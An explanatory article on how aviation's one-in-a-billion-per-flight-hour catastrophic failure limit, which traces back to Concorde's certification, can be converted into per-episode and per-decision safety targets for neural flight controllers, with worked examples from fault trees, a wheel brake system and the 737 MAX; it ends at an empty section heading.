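# From failures per flight hour to failures per episode: safety targets for neural controllers

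## Failure per flight hour, per episode and per decision

Civil aviation authorities limit the probability, per hour of flight, that an aircraft's systems will cause an accident. For the most serious failures, the limit is about one in a billion, a figure that grew out of the certification of Concorde. Engineers have long applied such limits to hydraulics, autopilots and other equipment, but they are harder to apply to a neural controller. The controller issues a new command many times a second, and its developers usually test it in episodes, such as landings or encounters with other aircraft. An hourly limit is of little use to them until they convert it into the units of their tests.

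### Neural controllers and what counts as their failure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets from data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report of the European aviation regulator and the company Daedalean, describes the common supervised form of training. When a function is too complex to program directly, the developer collects pairs of inputs and desired outputs and fits the network to them, so that it approximates the function.

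A neural controller is a network of this kind inside a control loop. Its inputs are sensor readings, such as airspeed, attitude, height, distance from the runway centreline and sometimes a camera image. Its outputs are commands to the control surfaces or the engines. A computer evaluates the network at a fixed rate, and each evaluation produces one decision, so a controller running at 50 Hz makes 180,000 decisions an hour. An episode is one run of the controller with a defined start and end.

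Safety engineers count events at the level of the aircraft, because counting a controller's wrong outputs would give a poor measure of danger. Unlike an image classifier's outputs, most of a controller's commands have no correct label to be compared with, since many different sequences of commands will land an aeroplane safely. If the controller orders slightly too much elevator at one time step, the aeroplane hardly moves in a fiftieth of a second, the next reading shows the deviation, and the next command corrects it. But a long run of commands, each very close to a good one, may carry the aeroplane off the side of the runway.

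Safety targets per flight hour apply to failure conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines the term for large aeroplanes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulations and leaves manufacturers free to propose another. A failure condition is a condition that affects the aeroplane, its occupants or other people, and that one or more failures or errors cause or help to cause. The definition takes account of the phase of flight, adverse weather and outside events such as bird strikes. An aeroplane leaving the runway at high speed during an automatic landing is a failure condition, but a single network output being two degrees off is not.

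### Severity classes and their probabilities

Early in a design, engineers list the ways each function of the aeroplane could stop or go wrong, then sort the resulting failure conditions by their effects. The FAA has five classes and sets a permitted probability for each.

| Class | Typical effects | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | At most inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
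| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress and possibly injuries among passengers | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to perform reliably, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

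The last column gives a fleet average, which is the number of times the failure condition is expected to occur over the whole life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by their total flight hours. In practice, engineers calculate the probability for a typical flight and divide it by the length of that flight. The words "on the order of" allow some tolerance. For the hazardous and catastrophic classes, the FAA says that a result off by a factor of three could still count as compliance.

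The catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is strict. If 1,000 aeroplanes each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 60 million hours, and the expected number of occurrences at that limit is about 0.06. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so an aeroplane with many catastrophic failure conditions has a larger total risk.

Besides setting the numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic failure condition, and it treats any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. On a plain reading, a network whose mistake could by itself destroy the aeroplane would break this requirement, however rare the mistake. A real design would need a monitor, a backup or a pilot able to take over, and the limit of 10⁻⁹ would apply to the combination. The calculations below cover the simplest case, in which the network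 has no such protection and is allotted the whole limit.

### How a deterministic network can have a failure probability

The parameters of an ordinary network stay fixed after training, so the same input always produces the same output. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study of an airport sign detector, Pai (2025) points out that such a network is systematically right or wrong on any given input. The randomness in its failures comes from the situations that the aeroplane happens to meet.

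Let *s* be a situation and let Op(*s*) be the probability density with which it arises in service. Let F(*s*) equal 1 if the controller fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

p = ∫ F(*s*) Op(*s*) d*s*

or, in words, the share of the situations met in service on which the controller fails. The distribution Op is the operational profile. The idea comes from software engineering, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) credits it to work by Musa in 1993. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) equates this share, for a classifier, with the "probability of failure on demand" in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. Under that equation a quantity familiar from machine learning, the error rate on new data, becomes a quantity familiar to safety engineers,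 provided that the new data follow the operational profile.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines *s* as a single input and assumes that successive inputs are independent. This assumption is reasonable for a classifier that receives photographs uploaded one at a time by strangers, but not for a controller, whose command at one moment affects what the sensors read at the next. For a controller, it is better to define *s* as everything that chance determines about an episode: the starting position and speed, the wind and its gusts, the light, the state of the runway, and the sensor noise. Given *s*, the network and the laws of flight determine the rest, and F(*s*) indicates whether the episode ended in the failure condition. The natural failure probability of a controller is therefore a probability per episode.

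Suppose that a landing controller always fails when a low sun shines on a wet runway from straight ahead, and only then. If one landing in a million takes place in such conditions, the failure probability is 10⁻⁶ per landing. An airline whose runways all point north and south might meet the glare far less often, and the same network would then have a far lower failure probability. The failure probability therefore depends on both the network and the operational profile. Pai raises this as a practical worry, since a gradual drift in the inputs would change the failure probability even if the network stayed the same. The failure probability is also an average over all landings, so it can be very low even though every landing into the glare fails.

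Random hardware failure, by contrast, depends mainly on time. A pump may run well today and break tomorrow under the same conditions. For a part with a constant failure rate λ, the probability of failure within a time *t* is 1 − exp(−λ*t*), or approximately λ*t* when λ*t* is small. A part with λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of failing on a two-hour flight. If an aircraft has two such parts that fail independently, and either can do the job alone, the probability of losing both is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This redundancy is how aircraft made of fallible parts meet the catastrophic limit. Two copies of one network bring no such gain, because they make the same mistake on the same input.

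Conventional software, like the network, is deterministic, and its faults appear only on certain inputs. Pai explains that the prevailing aviation guidelines nevertheless deliberately avoid giving software a failure rate. They ask instead for a development assurance level, which is a degree of rigour in finding and correcting errors that rises with the severity of a failure. Pai departs from this practice by using a single fault tree, a diagram that combines the failures of parts into the probability of a failure condition, for both the hardware failures and the network's insufficient performance, to which he assigns a probability. He concedes that the recommended practice admits only hardware failures in the fault tree.

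His case for doing so rests on imperfect generalisation. A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary code can correct it, but the developer of a network expects some error to remain on inputs that the training data did not cover, so that error needs a limit. This is a good argument for setting a requirement, but it helps less with verifying one, because the operational profile is never known exactly and the rarest situations are the hardest to estimate. Pai expects regulators to ask for both a development assurance level and a numerical target. How to convert one unit to the other is not settled. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter division of Leonardo, still lists a probability of failure per flight hour as a future development.

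### From the hour to the episode

The conversion runs from the flight hour to the flight, from the flight to the episode, and from the episode to the decision. Let *h* be the target per flight hour, *T* the average flight time in hours, *n* the average number of episodes per flight and *m* the number of decisions in an episode. Then

- flight target = *h* × *T*
- episode target = *h* × *T* / *n*
- decision target = *h* × *T* / (*n* × *m*), if every decision gets an equal share.

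The first line reverses the FAA's procedure of dividing the probability per flight by the flight time. The second line takes the number of episodes from how the airline uses the aeroplane. Most of the difficulty is in the third line, which depends on an assumption about how wrong decisions add up.

The running example is an invented aeroplane whose average flight lasts two hours and whose neural controller runs at 50 Hz. With *h* = 10⁻⁹, the flight target is 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the controller works throughout the flight, the whole flight is one episode of 360,000 decisions. If it works only during the landing, the episode lasts 20 seconds and contains 1,000 decisions. The formula would also give the landing a target of 2 × 10⁻⁹. But when a failure condition can arise only in one phase of flight, the FAA divides by one hour instead of the average flight time, so the landing target is 10⁻⁹.

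The number of episodes per flight can also be less than one. If a controller handles an emergency that arises on one flight in a hundred, then *n* = 0.01 and the episode target is 2 × 10⁻⁷, a hundred times looser than for an event that occurs once on every flight. Whether a manufacturer may use this looser target depends on the event. The FAA accepts probabilities for some operating and weather conditions when good statistics support them. For a discrete condition that the aeroplane is designed to handle, such as a landing in very low visibility, it usually wants the probability set to one.

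### Two extreme conversions for a single decision

Take the controller that runs all flight, and suppose first that any one wrong decision is fatal. Let *q* be the probability that a given decision is wrong. An hour contains 180,000 decisions, and the union bound limits the probability that at least one of them is wrong: it is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, here 180,000 × *q*. The bound holds whatever the dependence between the decisions. Setting the sum equal to the hourly target gives

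*q* = 10⁻⁹ / 180,000 ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A controller that meets this figure is certain to meet the hourly target. How much the bound overstates the risk depends on how the wrong decisions are distributed. If they are independent, the exact probability, 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰, is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ below 10⁻⁹.

Now suppose the decisions in an hour are either all wrong or all right, depending on some lasting circumstance such as a biased sensor or an unfamiliar kind of cloud. The probability that the hour contains a wrong decision is then *q*, so the decision target stays at 10⁻⁹. If the circumstance lasts for the whole two-hour flight, the target becomes 2 × 10⁻⁹, because a flight on which every decision is wrong still counts as one catastrophe.

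Under either assumption, the aeroplane has one catastrophe in a billion hours, but the error rate that a developer would have to find when testing the network on single inputs differs by a factor of 180,000. Real controllers usually fall between the two assumptions. Sensor readings a fiftieth of a second apart are almost identical, so the decisions based on them tend to be right or wrong together, while readings from different parts of a flight may have little in common. Satellite navigation engineers handle this intermediate case by estimating an effective number of independent samples.

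Both conversions assume that a wrong decision is fatal. If it is not, the tolerable error rate can be well above either figure. If only one wrong decision in a million leads to the failure condition, the union bound allows a million times as many wrong decisions, and 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ becomes 5.6 × 10⁻⁹. Systems that combine many outputs can tolerate far higher error rates. In Pai's braking system, which has a much milder target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, the network may miss a sign in one image out of ten, because a single missed image does no harm. He treats the images as independent in his calculation, though he acknowledges that they are not. The tolerable rate can also be lower than 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, because sensors, actuators and computers can cause the same failure condition and use up part of the hourly target, leaving less for the network.

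## Concorde and the origin of the one-in-a-billion figure

Early airworthiness rules set no failure rates. Tye and Lloyd (1981), in *Is it Safe?*, describe how authorities wrote separate requirements for each class of system, with some engineering detail, and allowed for failure by requiring, somewhat arbitrarily, duplicate or standby equipment. The aviation magazine Vertical quotes one such rule, which required guards on chain sprockets to stop the chain from jamming. These rules suited aircraft whose systems worked separately, but they were of little use for automatic landing, which British companies were developing in the late 1950s and which relied on many connected systems. According to *Aircraft system safety*, a doctoral thesis from City University in London, the companies asked the British authority for a reliability target, and it gave them one of the first requirements stated as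 a probability.

Concorde raised the same difficulty for a whole aircraft. Britain's Air Registration Board, which later became the Civil Aviation Authority, had worked on supersonic airworthiness since 1956. In 1960 it formed a committee whose work led to the joint Anglo-French standard for the aircraft, as *Progress Towards Certification with Concorde* (1971) recounts. One aim, according to *The Airworthiness Certification of Concorde* (1971), was for Concorde to be at least as airworthy as the subsonic jets then in service. The manufacturers borrowed methods from the American space programme, but according to the thesis, NASA had identified failures and their effects without estimating probabilities. Before the authorities could hold Concorde to the standard of the subsonic jets, they had to quantify those jets' safety record.

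### From one in a million to one in a billion

The FAA gives the derivation in a historical appendix to its 2024 circular. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. (By a comparison in Vertical, a person who lives to 100 lives for about 876,000 hours.) It estimated roughly that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused 10 percent of those accidents, so it wanted the systems of Concorde, taken together, to cause fewer than one per ten million hours. It later assumed that an aeroplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

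10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The Concorde standard contained only the first two factors. It classified hazards as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and set numerical limits for every class except catastrophic. For catastrophic failure conditions, the authority relied on the principle that no single failure, however improbable, should foreseeably cause such a condition, and it limited the combined probability of these conditions to 10⁻⁷.

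That combined limit was hard to apply. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the body through which European regulators then coordinated their rules, explained in its guidance on system design that nobody can say whether an aeroplane meets the limit until someone has analysed all its systems numerically and added up the results. A company that makes only the hydraulics cannot know how much of the 10⁻⁷ the other suppliers have used. During Concorde's certification the British authority found the exercise onerous and somewhat impractical, so it added the third factor in the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, which otherwise repeated the Concorde rules. A fixed limit of 10⁻⁹ for each failure condition let a supplier check its own work without seeing anyone else's.

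The JAA admitted that regulators had chosen the number 100 "arbitrarily". European guidance still uses the word, as a summary by the training company Sassofia (2024) shows.

*Aircraft system safety* dates the assumption earlier, to the first stages of Concorde's design, and describes the step from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ as a hundredfold improvement in safety. That description is wrong, because dividing a total among 100 failure conditions leaves the total unchanged. The thesis and the FAA give the same numbers.

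Vertical starts from a different accident rate. In its account, the world's aircraft had roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, and systems caused 10 percent of them, or four per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to be safer, so they set the limit at one per ten million hours and then divided by 100 as before. Both accounts give 10⁻⁹, but under the FAA's, the systems of a new aeroplane need only be as safe as those already flying, while under Vertical's they must be four times safer.

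The accounts may describe different points in the figure's history. The Concorde standard dates from the 1960s, so it cannot have been based on accident rates from the 1970s, but regulators could have used those rates to justify the same figure when they extended it to ordinary airliners. Part of the gap may also come from definitions, since the FAA counts severe accidents and Vertical does not say how severe the accidents it counts were.

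### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Later accident studies suggest alternatives to the 10 percent figure used in the derivation. *Aircraft system safety* reports that most agencies attribute the primary causes of fatal accidents about 80 percent to human factors and 20 percent to system failures. It also cites a study of 728 accidents between 1985 and 2004 in which removing one causal factor might have prevented the accident. That factor was design in 47 cases, or about 6.5 percent. Using 20 percent, the derivation gives 2 × 10⁻⁹ per failure condition, and using 6.5 percent, it gives 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both results are within a factor of three of the official figure, which is the tolerance the FAA allows.

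The number of failure conditions matters more, because it could be wrong by a factor of ten. The table shows how this number affects an aeroplane whose failure conditions are all exactly at the limit. The third column uses the fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes described earlier, which flies a total of 60 million hours.

| Catastrophic failure conditions | Combined rate per flight hour at 10⁻⁹ each | Expected occurrences in 60 million hours | Limit for each that would keep the combined rate at 10⁻⁷ |
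|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 6 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

With 1,000 failure conditions, the systems alone could cause as many severe accidents as the British authority had attributed to all causes. These are upper limits, and many failure conditions have a calculated probability well below 10⁻⁹. In an example in the thesis from the equipment maker Goodrich, the probability of losing all four direct-current supplies on an aircraft, including both batteries, is 5.34 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour, about a nineteenth of what the rules permit.

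The count also depends on how finely engineers divide the failures. Vertical observes that only a few conditions can be catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft, such as unrecoverable loss of control. Loss of control has an allowance of 10⁻⁹ if engineers list it as one failure condition, but 3 × 10⁻⁹ if they list a runaway elevator, a runaway rudder and a false autopilot command separately. The target for a neural controller therefore depends on which failure condition the controller contributes to and how broadly the manufacturer has defined that condition.

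The FAA says that it adopted numerical probabilities mainly to stop the spread of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. A fixed limit per failure condition achieves this only in part, because new functions add failure conditions, and each one raises the total probability permitted. Suppose that the aeroplane in the running example has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and that its manufacturer adds networks for landing, taxiing and collision avoidance, each with four new ones. The permitted total rises from 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.12 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping the old total would mean lowering the limit for each condition to 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The increase is small compared with the uncertainties in the calculation, but it would not stay small if networks took over dozens of tasks.

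A network that replaces a conventional autopilot probably adds nothing to the count of failure conditions, because the relevant ones are already on the list. But if it replaces a human pilot, it adds to the count, because accidents once attributed to pilot error become system failures. The aeroplane could then be safer overall even though its systems cause more accidents. The original derivation does not allow for this, because it takes the systems' share of accidents from a record in which pilots made most of the mistakes.

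The limit is only loosely tied to the count of 100, as other classes of aircraft show. The FAA has accepted looser limits for small aeroplanes, as high as 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for catastrophic failure conditions in the simplest single-engined types. At that limit, the strictest conversion for a 50 Hz controller gives 5.6 × 10⁻¹² per decision instead of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. According to Vertical, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ to electric vertical take-off aircraft intended to carry passengers over congested areas. If such an aircraft had only 30 catastrophic failure conditions, its systems as a whole would have to be about three times safer than an airliner's.

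### The figure in American guidance since 1982

The FAA's rule for large aeroplanes has contained probability terms such as "extremely improbable" since 1970, when the agency also began requiring manufacturers to consider several faults at once. The numbers came later, in the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982). This first circular sorted an aeroplane's functions into non-essential, essential and critical. Failure conditions arising from essential functions had to have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less, and those from critical functions 10⁻⁹ or less. The FAA described the ranges as goals and treated them as overlapping because probability estimates are inexact.

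The FAA's 1988 revision classified failure conditions instead of functions, as minor, major or catastrophic, and kept the figures of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The major class now covered all probabilities between those figures, and effects ranging from mild discomfort to a crew too overloaded to be relied on, so manufacturers had to agree on an acceptable probability for each case with the certification office. The JAA avoided this by keeping the British "hazardous" class, which had its own probability range. The FAA's revision also excluded software from the numerical method, on the ground that nobody can feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors that remain in a program after testing.

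A joint working group then drafted a common text for Europe and America. According to *Aircraft system safety*, this text reached the FAA for review in 2001. EASA adopted the group's recommendations in 2003, but the FAA did not revise its own rule until it issued *System Safety Assessments* (2024). That rule and the circular published with it finally gave the FAA a separate hazardous class.

The main substantive change in 2024 concerned latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. Suppose a backup part is broken and undetected on one flight in ten, and the main part has a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing per hour. If the two failures are independent, their combined probability is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the numerical limit. Yet on one flight in ten, a failure of the main part alone would be catastrophic. The older rules allowed the FAA to certify such a design.

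Under the new rule, manufacturers must eliminate latent failures of this kind where practical and limit the rest. One method the FAA accepts for limiting them is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1/1,000. A part with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ stayed the same through every revision, but the FAA changed how it applies to functions used in only one phase of flight. In 1982 the agency wanted the probability calculated for that phase and expressed per take-off or per landing. In 1988 it wanted the acceptable probability expressed "in terms of" the operation's actual duration. The 2024 circular uses the division by one hour described earlier.

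For the 20-second landing in the running example, the 1982 and 2024 methods both allow 10⁻⁹ per landing. Taken literally, the 1988 wording would allow 10⁻⁹ per hour for only those 20 seconds, or 5.6 × 10⁻¹² per landing, which is 180 times stricter. Anyone who takes a target from an older certification document needs to check which edition it follows.

### What "extremely improbable" means

The law requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", and 10⁻⁹ is a guide to what that means. In 1982 the FAA applied the term to events so unlikely that engineers need not assume they would ever occur, unless their judgement told them otherwise. It now defines the term as a failure condition not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. The FAA says its broader aim was to prevent such failures on any large aeroplane covered by the rule, but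 because it certifies one type at a time, it asks each manufacturer to meet the requirement only for that type.

The definition applies to each failure condition separately, so it is consistent to anticipate none of them individually and still expect several catastrophes from the whole list, such as the six in the table for 100 failure conditions.

The FAA says that 10⁻⁹ is only for evaluating what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and is not a goal or an expectation for the accident rate. The phrase fits broken parts, since manufacturers have records of how often parts fail. It is less clear that it fits the mistakes of a trained network, which Pai includes in the same calculation.

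Even if the calculated probability of a failure condition is below 10⁻⁹, the manufacturer has not complied if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur. The tolerance of a factor of three exists because data on component failure rates are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, but the FAA still expects manufacturers to handle the uncertainty conservatively.

### Criticism of the figure and the FAA's reply

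A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can confirm the figure by flying an aeroplane before certification. Engineers calculate it instead, from the failure rates of components and from assumptions about which failures are independent. The calculation can be badly wrong. The consultancy R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *System Safety Assessment Course* (2008) gives the case of an aircraft with three channels of electrical power, each with a failure probability of 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. If the channels fail independently, the probability of losing all three is

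(9.5 × 10⁻⁴)³ ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight.

In service, total failure was several hundred times more frequent than predicted by multiplying the channels' failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if nothing can disable several channels together, and the service record showed that this assumption was wrong. The FAA now requires manufacturers to look for common causes such as shared sensors, fluid leaks and design errors, but an analyst who overlooked one would still obtain a figure that appeared to comply.

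According to *Aircraft system safety*, Concorde engineers in the British Aircraft Corporation's reliability group learned early to beware of becoming "probability happy", meaning so absorbed in the numbers that they neglected engineering judgement. Manipulating figures to reach a required total could hide more basic questions about how the systems performed and affected one another.

The FAA has kept the values used for Concorde because it considers the safety achieved in service still acceptable. It credits that safety to fail-safe design and to the combination of numerical and qualitative guidance. The service record is good evidence that the whole practice works, but weaker evidence for 10⁻⁹ itself. A limit of 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹⁰ might have produced the same record if redundancy and careful engineering account for most of the safety.

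In its 2024 rule, the FAA acknowledged that system failures had caused accidents and incidents, and that inadequate standards for latent failures had contributed to some of them. Vertical adds that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment hold over an aircraft type's whole operational life, though investigators may re-examine them after an accident. A type may therefore have a good safety record even if some of the probabilities in its certification documents are wrong.

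The argument from experience is weaker still for neural controllers. The aircraft in the service record used redundant hardware with known failure rates and software developed under strict assurance. The FAA lets a manufacturer cite a similar system's service history only if the design and operating conditions are both closely similar. A conventional autopilot's history would not qualify as evidence for a network that lands the aeroplane from camera images.

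## A wheel brake system and the division of the target among subsystems

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to one failure condition of the whole aeroplane. Several systems can usually contribute to the same condition, so engineers have to divide the limit among them before the maker of any one part, such as a neural controller, knows what figure to meet.

The wheel brake system in SAE's *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example* is a well-known teaching example of this division. The document shows one way to apply the industry's development guidelines. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues rebuilt the example as a computer model for a joint project of Boeing and an Italian research institute, and listed failure probabilities for its components in *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (2015).

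The aeroplane is fictional, carries 300 to 350 passengers on flights of about five hours, and has brakes on eight wheels. In the redundant version of the design, two computers read the brake pedal positions and wheel speeds and send electrical commands to valves in a "green" hydraulic circuit. If the green circuit loses pressure or both computers fail, a selector valve switches to a "blue" circuit, where the pedals work the valves mechanically. An accumulator, which stores pressurised fluid, supplies the blue circuit if its pump fails.

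### How severity sets the number

Engineers call the listing and sorting of failure conditions a functional hazard assessment. It fixes the permitted probabilities before anyone has analysed the design. For the brakes, it led to these requirements among others:

| Failure condition | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Loss of all braking during a landing or an abandoned take-off | 10⁻⁷ |
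| Uncommanded braking that locks all wheels, before V1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Uncommanded braking of all wheels, after V1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Undetected, uncommanded braking of one wheel during take-off, without locking | 10⁻⁹ |

V1 is the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon the take-off. The limit for uncommanded braking of all the wheels is 100 times stricter after V1 than before it, presumably because an aeroplane that brakes late in its take-off run may be unable either to take off or to stop on the runway.

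Classification also depends on what engineers expect of the crew. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors. If pilots can recognise a failure and correct it without exceptional skill or an excessive workload, the analyst may assume that they will, which in effect sets their probability of failure to zero.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on that assumption. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. According to a 2019 safety recommendation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing classified unintended activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it in time. Its permitted probability was therefore on the order of 10⁻⁵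 per hour. The classification also allowed MCAS to rely on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, because the ban on single failures covers only catastrophic failure conditions.

In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from such a sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, and two aeroplanes crashed, killing 346 people. The Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilot responses had left out the other alerts that a failed sensor would trigger. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter, and a single sensor would have been unacceptable however reliable it was. Correct calculations later in the analysis would not have fixed the wrong classification.

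In its 2024 circular, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, and not to use crew action as a substitute for sound design. The advice matters for a neural controller that lands an aeroplane in 20 seconds, because a pilot would have very little time to notice a failure and take over.

### How AND and OR gates divide a target

A fault tree has the failure condition at the top and its possible causes below, joined by gates. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough, so engineers add their probabilities (the union bound). An AND gate means all the causes must occur together, so engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the causes are independent.

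Engineers allocate a target by working down the fault tree. A target of 10⁻⁹ above an OR gate with ten equal causes leaves 10⁻¹⁰ for each. The same target above an AND gate with two equal causes leaves about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for each, the square root of 10⁻⁹. In the brake example, one computer has a failure probability of 2.17 × 10⁻⁴, about 2,000 times the limit for losing all braking. If two such computers fail independently, the probability that both fail is 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, less than half the limit.

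Bozzano and colleagues needed figures for smaller parts than the fault trees in AIR6110 contained, so they divided the published totals further. A monitor inside each computer had a published probability of 8 × 10⁻⁷. They shared what remained equally among the other 24 parts:

(2.17 × 10⁻⁴ − 8 × 10⁻⁷) / 24 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁶.

For the green circuit, they divided 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ among three valves and gave the most complex one a slightly larger share. These shares are assumed rather than measured failure rates, so the results below are better evidence about the design than about any real brake.

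### Results for two brake designs

The simplest design has one computer and one hydraulic circuit. Bozzano and colleagues calculated a probability of 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ for losing all braking, about 1,450 times the limit. They found 17 parts of the computer whose failure could cause the loss alone: eight that issue brake commands, eight that control the anti-skid function, and the monitor. The probabilities of these parts account for almost the entire result:

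16 × (9 × 10⁻⁶) + 8 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.45 × 10⁻⁴.

The design had no way to cut off a failed computer. If the wheels were skidding, a faulty computer could keep releasing all the brakes when the pilot needed them.

In the redundant design, no single failure removes all braking, and the calculated probability falls to 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰. Six pairs of failures contribute nearly all of it:

| Pair of failures | Probability |
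|---|---|
| Both pedal sensors (two ways of failing each, so four pairs) | 4 × (5 × 10⁻⁶)² = 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Selector valve stuck, green pump failed | 10⁻⁵ × 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Selector valve stuck, green shutoff valve closed | 10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

More than 1,000 combinations of three failures add about 10⁻¹². The computation timed out on larger combinations, so the published figure is a lower bound, though those combinations should add very little.

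The component figures have no stated unit. If they are probabilities per flight, their total can be compared directly with the limit, which the FAA applies per flight when a failure condition is specific to one phase of flight. If they are rates per hour, each part is five times as likely to fail during a five-hour flight, and the chance that both parts in a pair fail is 25 times as high, which raises the total to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. The design meets the limit of 10⁻⁷ either way, but its margin shrinks from a factor of about 220 to about nine.

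The same design appears to fail badly on the braking of a single wheel. The calculated probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, against a limit of 10⁻⁹, and nine single failures can cause it. But the limit covers only undetected braking, and the model has no detector. To meet the limit, an independent detector could miss at most

10⁻⁹ / (1.2 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁶

of the cases, or about eight in a million. A monitor for a neural controller has to meet a requirement of the same form.

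Bozzano and colleagues also found that the accumulator was wrongly placed downstream of the selector valve. There it could feed the blue brakes while the green ones were in use, and a fault in it could contribute to uncommanded braking. AIR6110 reports the problem only in a later design. The low probability of losing all braking did not reveal the problem, because uncommanded braking is a different failure condition.

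### Single failures and hidden failures

For catastrophic failure conditions, the FAA requires designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, regardless of its probability. A manufacturer therefore cannot justify omitting a backup by arguing that a part fails less than once in a billion hours. The FAA excuses a failure that any knowledgeable person would agree could not realistically happen, but it does not let manufacturers use probabilities to show this.

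The FAA also generally rejects designs in which a single failure becomes catastrophic in certain weather or operating conditions, unless those conditions are extremely remote (on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less). By analogy, it would probably reject the landing controller described earlier, which fails whenever a low sun shines on a wet runway, because those conditions arise on one landing in a million, about ten times too often.

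Some rules limit the effect of a failure instead of its frequency. The FAA exempts certain single brake failures from the probability requirements because a separate rule ensures that they can at most double the braking distance. The agency says the circumstances of such failures vary too much to determine how often they would occur or how they would end. A designer could similarly restrict how far a neural controller can move a control surface, if the aeroplane could tolerate the worst command within that range.

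Hidden failures can undo the benefit of an AND gate. The selector valve in the brake system stays in one position on a normal flight, so it could stick without anyone noticing. If the 10⁻⁵ figure is a probability per flight and nobody tests the valve for 1,000 flights, the probability that it is stuck rises to about 10⁻². The two pairs of failures that involve the valve then have a combined probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the limit. Under the FAA's 1/1,000 criterion, someone would have to test the valve every 100 flights, which would keep the combined probability below about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸.

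With a sensor to report a stuck valve, the failure would not stay hidden. If such a sensor is impractical, the FAA prefers automatic tests at power-up or checks before the first flight of the day over maintenance at long intervals.

### Why software has an assurance level

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the two brake computers makes sense if their hardware fails independently. But if both run the same program, a programming error could disable both at once, and the figure of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ would not include that risk.

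The FAA distinguishes such errors from failures. An error is a mistake by a person, for example in the requirements, design or implementation, and it may cause a failure. Engineers could once find errors by testing a simple system exhaustively, but a complex system has too many states for this, so the FAA accepts development assurance instead.

The industry's guidelines have five levels, from A for software that could cause a catastrophic failure condition to E for software with no effect on safety. At level A, developers must trace the requirements to the code and test whether each condition in a program's decisions can independently change the outcome. The level is a judgement about how carefully people worked, so it does not imply that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

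This method works poorly for neural networks. The program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with few decisions to test. Developers could examine every line without learning how the controller behaves in low sun, because that behaviour depends on the trained parameters.

### The dispute over failure rates for networks

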